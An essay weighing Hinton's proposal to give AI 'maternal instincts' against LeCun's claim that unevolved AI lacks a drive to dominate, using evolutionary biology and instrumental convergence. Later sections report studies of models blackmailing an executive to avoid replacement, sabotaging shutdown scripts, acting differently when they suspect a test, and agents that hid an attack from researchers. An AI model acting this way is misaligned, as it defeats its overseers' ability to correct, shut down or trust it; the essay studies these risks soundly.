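Parents look after children far weaker than themselves for years, and many people would like a powerful AI system to do the same for humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, has argued that because AI systems did not evolve, they will lack the urge to dominate that people inherited.

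### A mother governed by her baby

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton said companies could not keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would get around any restraint. He wanted the systems to care about people instead. His model was a mother controlled by her baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such a system.

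Hinton has repeated the idea many times. He said he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can fire an assistant but not their mother (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In Toronto in 2026, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He presented it again that October at a festival in Tenerife, where ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasted his AI mother with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners.

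The mother and baby serve as both an existence proof and the basis of a design proposal. The example is sound as an existence proof, but it shows less than Hinton suggests. A baby's cry can get an exhausted adult out of bed, but the mother still decides what the baby eats, when it sleeps and whether it gets an injection. The example therefore shows that a stronger mind can serve a weaker one's interests, but not that the weaker one can stay in charge. That might be enough for someone whose main fear is extinction, but it is not enough for the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who told Egan that nobody should have to give up human dignity and agency.

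A baby also grows up, and within about 20 years it may be as capable as its mother, so ordinary families provide no evidence about care across a permanent gap in ability. Parents who look after a severely disabled child for life are a closer match, and Hinton mentioned them in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. But even these parents and their child are both human, with similar needs and feelings.

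LeCun has a different model of a weaker mind directing a stronger one. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to research students who may be cleverer than their supervisor, and expects that "we will still be their boss". This relationship is common and often works well, but a student is at most a little cleverer than the supervisor and needs the supervisor's approval to graduate. Hinton is asking about a system far more capable than people that needs nothing from them.

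### Hamilton's rule and adoption

A proposal to give AI maternal instincts has to satisfy all four premises of the argument from evolution. The first is easy to defend, because parental care evolved separately in mammals, birds, many fish and some insects, and it clearly keeps young animals alive.

By Hamilton's rule, selection favours such care when *rB* > *C*, with the benefit and the cost counted in expected offspring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mother who fights off a predator loses an average of 0.2 future offspring because she may be hurt. Her infant gains 1.2, because it is more likely to survive and breed. For a mother and child the relatedness *r* is 0.5, so

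0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 > 0.2,

and selection favours fighting. It would also favour an aunt who fought (0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3), but not a cousin (0.125 × 1.2 = 0.15).

Between an AI system and a human, *r* is 0. The left side is then 0 whatever the benefit, so kin selection would never favour an AI system that gave up anything for a person. But copies of the same model are identical, so *r* between them is 1. If models reproduced and competed as animals do, kin selection would favour loyalty to their copies.

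But Hinton wants designers to install the care, not wait for it to evolve. Hamilton's rule explains why care spread among animals, but it doesn't describe what happens in a mother's brain. She can't detect genes, and instead responds to cues that usually came from her own young. Other infants can provide the same cues. People adopt unrelated children and love them. A ewe learns her lamb's smell soon after birth and then drives other lambs away, but a shepherd can get her to accept an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin.

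The mechanism doesn't require pregnancy. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt housed newborn pups with rats that had never given birth. At first the rats showed no maternal behaviour, but after about a week they carried the pups to a nest and crouched over them. Males did this too. LeCun says in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that, as a side effect of parental instincts, people and many animals also protect helpless or cute creatures of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat.

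This is a good reply to the objection that AI systems and people are not related. Engineers might attach a caring mechanism to signs of human welfare, as a shepherd attaches a ewe to an orphan. The same examples show how the mechanism can go wrong. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls as fast as a whole brood of warblers, and its foster parents bring it as much food as they would bring the brood. Another AI system might likewise learn to send messages that seem more human and more desperate than any a person would write.

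Choosing the cue for an AI system's care is hard even without an impostor. If the system responds to helplessness, its care may fade when people do well, or it may find reasons to keep them helpless. BetaKit describes a slide on which Hinton said the AI should want people to be happy and to realise their full potential. Many parents want this for their children, but a baby's cry signals need, so designers would have to find another cue for whether people are happy and realising their potential.

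### Weaning and abandonment

Selection produced maternal care with limits, not the unconditional devotion that people associate with motherhood. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed that a mother and her child should often disagree about how much care the child gets. The mother is equally related to all her children, but the child is fully related to itself and only half related to a full sibling, so it should want more care than its mother has reason to give.

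Weaning is the standard example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the *t*-th month of nursing raises a child's chance of survival by 24/*t* percentage points, and each month lowers a future sibling's chance by 2 points. The mother does best to stop when the benefit falls to 2 points, at 12 months. The child counts its sibling's loss at half value, so it does best if nursing continues until the benefit falls to 1 point, at 24 months. If the future sibling will have a different father, the child counts the loss at a quarter of its value, and its best stopping point is 48 months.

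Trivers expected children to use psychological tactics in this conflict, such as acting younger or needier than they are, and mothers to evolve some resistance to them. A mother's control over her response is therefore part of the evolved system. An AI system that cared equally about 8 billion people would constantly face the same kind of choice, and would often refuse one person for the sake of others. These refusals could be fair, but the person refused would not be controlling the system.

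A mother may also give up a child altogether. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that a human mother's commitment depends on her circumstances, including how much help she can expect from the father and relatives. She described the foundling homes of 18th- and 19th-century Europe, where poor mothers left enormous numbers of babies, a large share of whom died. Hamilton's rule shows how selection could favour such behaviour. If a famine cuts the infant's expected gain in the earlier example from 1.2 to 0.3, *rB* is only 0.15, less than the mother's cost of 0.2.

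Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best for their children whatever the children's abilities. Many do, but the evolved trait also includes a tendency to withdraw care when the prospects are bad, and designers would not want an AI system to decide whether to care for humanity on that basis. The third premise therefore holds for only part of the trait. The most promising part is the bond after attachment has formed. Hrdy noted that mothers who had begun to nurse a baby were much less likely to abandon it. Researchers could study what keeps the bond stable after that point, and try to leave out the earlier assessment of whether the child is worth the effort.

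### Care without a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard considers Hinton's proposal implausible because AI systems lack the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care needs. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees, but argues that real care also depends on feelings that both sides share, and that simulated emotion, unlike a mother's care, is often strategic.

Thagard may be right about whether an AI system could love anyone, but safety depends on the narrower question of whether the system reliably protects people when doing so requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. A hormone matters to that question because it changes a mother's priorities, and some other physical process might have the same effect in a machine. Rosenblatt's results with rats weaken the case that the particular hormones of pregnancy are necessary, though all his animals had mammalian brains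 and bodies.

Thagard's objection is stronger as a point about stability. A mother can't rewire her hypothalamus, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its own code. In the interview with Zhao, Hinton answered that an AI that cared about people wouldn't want to, because it would know they would suffer. Most mothers, he argued, would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts for the same reason.

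This works only if the system cares about the people themselves. Hinton also said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. Someone who merely hated the sound could wear earplugs, and Byrnes worried about this temptation to look away. Hinton's answer also covers only changes that the system chooses with full understanding. Further training by a company, or a series of small changes that each seem harmless, could erode the care. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Hinton questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system able to alter its own code.

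His backup plan is that good AI mothers would restrain a rogue one. How much this helps depends on whether the mothers fail independently. Suppose there are ten AI mothers and each has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least six go wrong is about 1 in 7,000. If they are copies of one model and would share any hidden fault, the chance that all ten go wrong is 10 per cent.

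LeCun responded to Hinton in 2025 by calling the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". In LeCun's design, the system can act only to achieve goals that people give it, within built-in guardrails. Written as a rule, it chooses the action *a* that

minimises cost(*a*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*,

where *g*ᵢ(*a*) measures how far the predicted results of the action would break the guardrail. LeCun's examples include obedience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards these as the machine's equivalent of instincts.

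The two men differ more than LeCun suggested. LeCun wants obedience built in, whereas Hinton thinks obedience will fail and people should accept being the babies. The kitchen-knife rule is plausible because a robot can measure how far its arm is from a person. Obedience and empathy are far harder to write as a formula, for much the same reason that genes have trouble specifying a wish to be liked. They can also conflict, for example when a user orders the system to hurt someone. LeCun would then have to decide which guardrail takes priority, without guidance from evolution.

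Other critics reject the roles Hinton assigns. Emmett Shear of Softmax told the same Las Vegas conference that people should build cooperative relationships with AI systems instead of trying to instil human values. A column from the Association for Psychological Science makes people the parents, since people have always had to raise independent beings who share their values but can also reject them. Yudkowsky's detached lever objection applies to this version, because children inherit brains that respond to such care and an AI may not have that response built in.

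### The argument from absent selection

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador used evolution to argue that people had little to fear from AI. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human ancestors, who used intelligence to gain status and mates. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

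Zador and LeCun concluded from the behavior of other clever animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case in 2018 in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He compared the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes will start to carry off cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argued that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the two occur together in people only because natural selection is competitive. A designed system, in his view, could be as selfless as the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cook themselves for people to eat. Edge's *The Values Of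 Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that only a fully Darwinian process could give a creature independent purposes like those of people.

The same reasoning offers an answer to a popular comparison between people and gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. *The selfish machine* points out that selection shaped both gorillas and people, so their history may be a poor guide to a mind that selection did not shape. The paper then goes on to question this reassurance.

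Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to rule. But the elephants show only that an intelligent animal can lack the drive to dominate. Selection shaped female elephants as well as males, so comparing them can't show what a mind would be like if selection hadn't shaped it. Concluding that AI systems will not seek control also requires ruling out every other way they might come to seek it.

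### Sub-goals that need no instinct

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and gathering resources. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A chess program that could plan in the real world would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. Hinton's example is that the goal of travelling to America creates the sub-goal of getting to an airport, even if nobody mentions airports. Omohundro also listed protecting one's present goals among these drives. This drive is why Hinton expects an AI mother to remain caring, but it would make an uncaring system resist change just as strongly.

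Alex Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each outcome's value is drawn at random in the same way, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for a quarter of possible goals and staying on is best for three quarters. If the agent can choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, then staying on is best for 99 per cent of possible goals.

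The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real systems. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a trained model may not pursue any goal as consistently as the ideal agent in the proof. Developers can also penalise interference with the off switch. Suppose a system earns 100 points for a day's work and has a 5 per cent chance of being shut down first. Disabling the switch raises its expected score by 5 points, so a penalty of 10 is enough to deter it. But if the system can earn 100 points a day for 1,000 days, with the same risk every day, its expected total is only about 1,900 points with the switch in place and 100,000 without it, so a penalty of 10 is far too small. The pressure to survive therefore depends heavily on how long the system pursues its goal and how open-ended that goal is.

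An earlier form of this worry was that a machine would follow an order too literally. Pinker thought that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Hinton partly agrees. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagines people asking an AI system to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system gets rid of the people, while a really smart one realises that they wanted a better world to live in. But understanding someone's intention doesn't guarantee acting on it. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands what people want and uses that to deceive them.

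Hinton also told his interviewer that a very capable system would often take control simply because that is the way to get things done. This is a problem for his own proposal, because mothers often take control of their children's lives for the children's good. Maternal care might therefore remove a system's wish to harm people without removing its reason to overrule them.

### Selection by companies and users

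The claim that AI systems escape selection is doubtful. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), pointed out that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Models differ, some of the differences affect which models companies keep and copy, and new models inherit features of old ones. He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour systems that gain influence, and would penalise anyone who slowed down for safety.

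Such selection could work quickly. If a feature makes a model 10 per cent more likely to be copied in each round, the share of models with that feature would rise from 1 to 50 per cent in about 48 rounds, or 12 years at four rounds a year. With a 50 per cent advantage, the same rise would take less than 3 years. Natural selection on humans would need at least 280 years with that larger advantage, at 25 years a generation.

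Users' attachment to a model can keep it running even if the model has no survival instinct. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They had become attached to the model's manner.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders chose tame animals, much as companies choose useful and compliant models. The comparison is fair for models that a company tests and can withdraw. It becomes less fair if systems start to copy themselves or run businesses with little supervision, or if buyers reward whichever system gets results without checking how it gets them. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, so a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would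 still be chosen.

Hendrycks's argument is a warning about incentives and can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave. But it means that Zador and LeCun's premise, that AI systems face no selection, could become less true every year.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

In 2018 Pinker wrote that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Since then researchers have watched models resist replacement, usually in situations they had designed for the purpose. In the best-known case, an email assistant learns of an executive's affair. In June 2025 Anthropic published results for 16 models from several companies. Its own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

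Hinton went too far when he told Zhao that an AI will spontaneously decide to do this. The researchers had arranged the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they showed it the compromising emails. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real, but its remarks may not be a reliable guide to what it had recognised.

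The models' instructions explain much of another result, in which models interfered with a shutdown. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown came first even if the problems were unfinished, and the sabotage stopped. Palisade later found that some newer models resisted despite clear instructions, at rates that depended heavily on the wording.

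Training text also explains some of the behaviour. In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved systems cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Hinton has recommended a similar remedy, telling Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

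None of this is evidence of an inborn will to live. A model that sabotages a shutdown script to finish its math problems is pursuing the task it was given, and one that blackmails an executive may be continuing a familiar kind of story. These explanations help in choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions help with the first problem and different training text helps with the second. They are less reassuring about the danger, because people also give unclear instructions to systems in real use.

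An attack outside staged tests supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Hinton, as reported by Ma, people had told the agents to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and the agents worked out how to cooperate and then hid what they had done from the researchers. The behavior in that account can be explained without a drive for dominance, because the agents were pursuing an assigned task and deception was useful for it.

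### The same four premises

Hinton's proposal and the argument from absent selection both depend on the four premises, but the second argument needs some of them to fail.

| | Giving AI maternal care | Expecting no urge to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection produced the trait to solve a problem | Well supported | Plausible for people, though the drive varies between species and sexes |
| The AI system faces that problem | No, since it has no young and no human kin | Must be false, but long tasks and competition can both reward control |
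| Solving the problem serves the designers' aims | Only in part, because evolved care is conditional | Must be false, but designers do reward systems for getting things done |
| The mechanism will work in an AI system | Nobody knows how to build it | Neither the human mechanism nor a substitute may be present, but planning and imitation are possible substitutes |

Both arguments are weakest where they infer something about an AI system from the history of a different kind of mind. Hinton can respond by building the mechanism and testing it. The other side has the harder task of showing that nothing in the system produces the drive to dominate that selection produced in people.

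The less likely other causes are to make an AI seek control, the more its lack of an evolutionary history lowers the risk. Suppose natural selection alone would give an intelligent system a tendency to seek control with a probability of 50 per cent, and sub-goals, imitation and commercial competition together would do so with a probability of 30 per cent. If the causes are independent, the probability that a system exposed to all of them has the tendency is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65 per cent. Without natural selection, it is 30 per cent. If the other causes together had a probability of only 2 per cent, removing natural selection would lower the total from 51 to 2 per cent.

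Zador and LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on the second number, which can't be estimated from the absence of natural selection. That absence also can't help anyone tell a safe model from a dangerous one, because neither evolved by natural selection. Shutdown tests can help distinguish them, provided that the model doesn't detect the test.
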